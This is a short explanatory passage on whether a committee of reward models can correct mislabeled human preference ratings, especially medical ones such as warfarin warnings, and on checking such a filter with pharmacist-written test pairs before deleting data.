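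Reward models don't have to repeat every mistake in the ratings, though. They start as language models trained on a lot of text, probably including warnings about warfarin, and that knowledge may outweigh a slight majority of bad labels. This could be one reason a committee of reward models can improve data that people rated. The committee is more likely to correct labels about a well-known drug interaction than an obscure one, so a filter that does well on average may still do badly on the subjects where raters most need help.

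Developers can test the filter before they delete anything. They could have a pharmacist write 100 medical pairs with known answers, mix them into the dataset with correct labels, and count how many the filter flags. Writing the pairs would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. Yeh and Li suggest a similar benchmark with partly verified labels for future work. If the filter flags many of the pharmacist's warnings as errors, developers should have a pharmacist check the medical data instead of using the filter on it.
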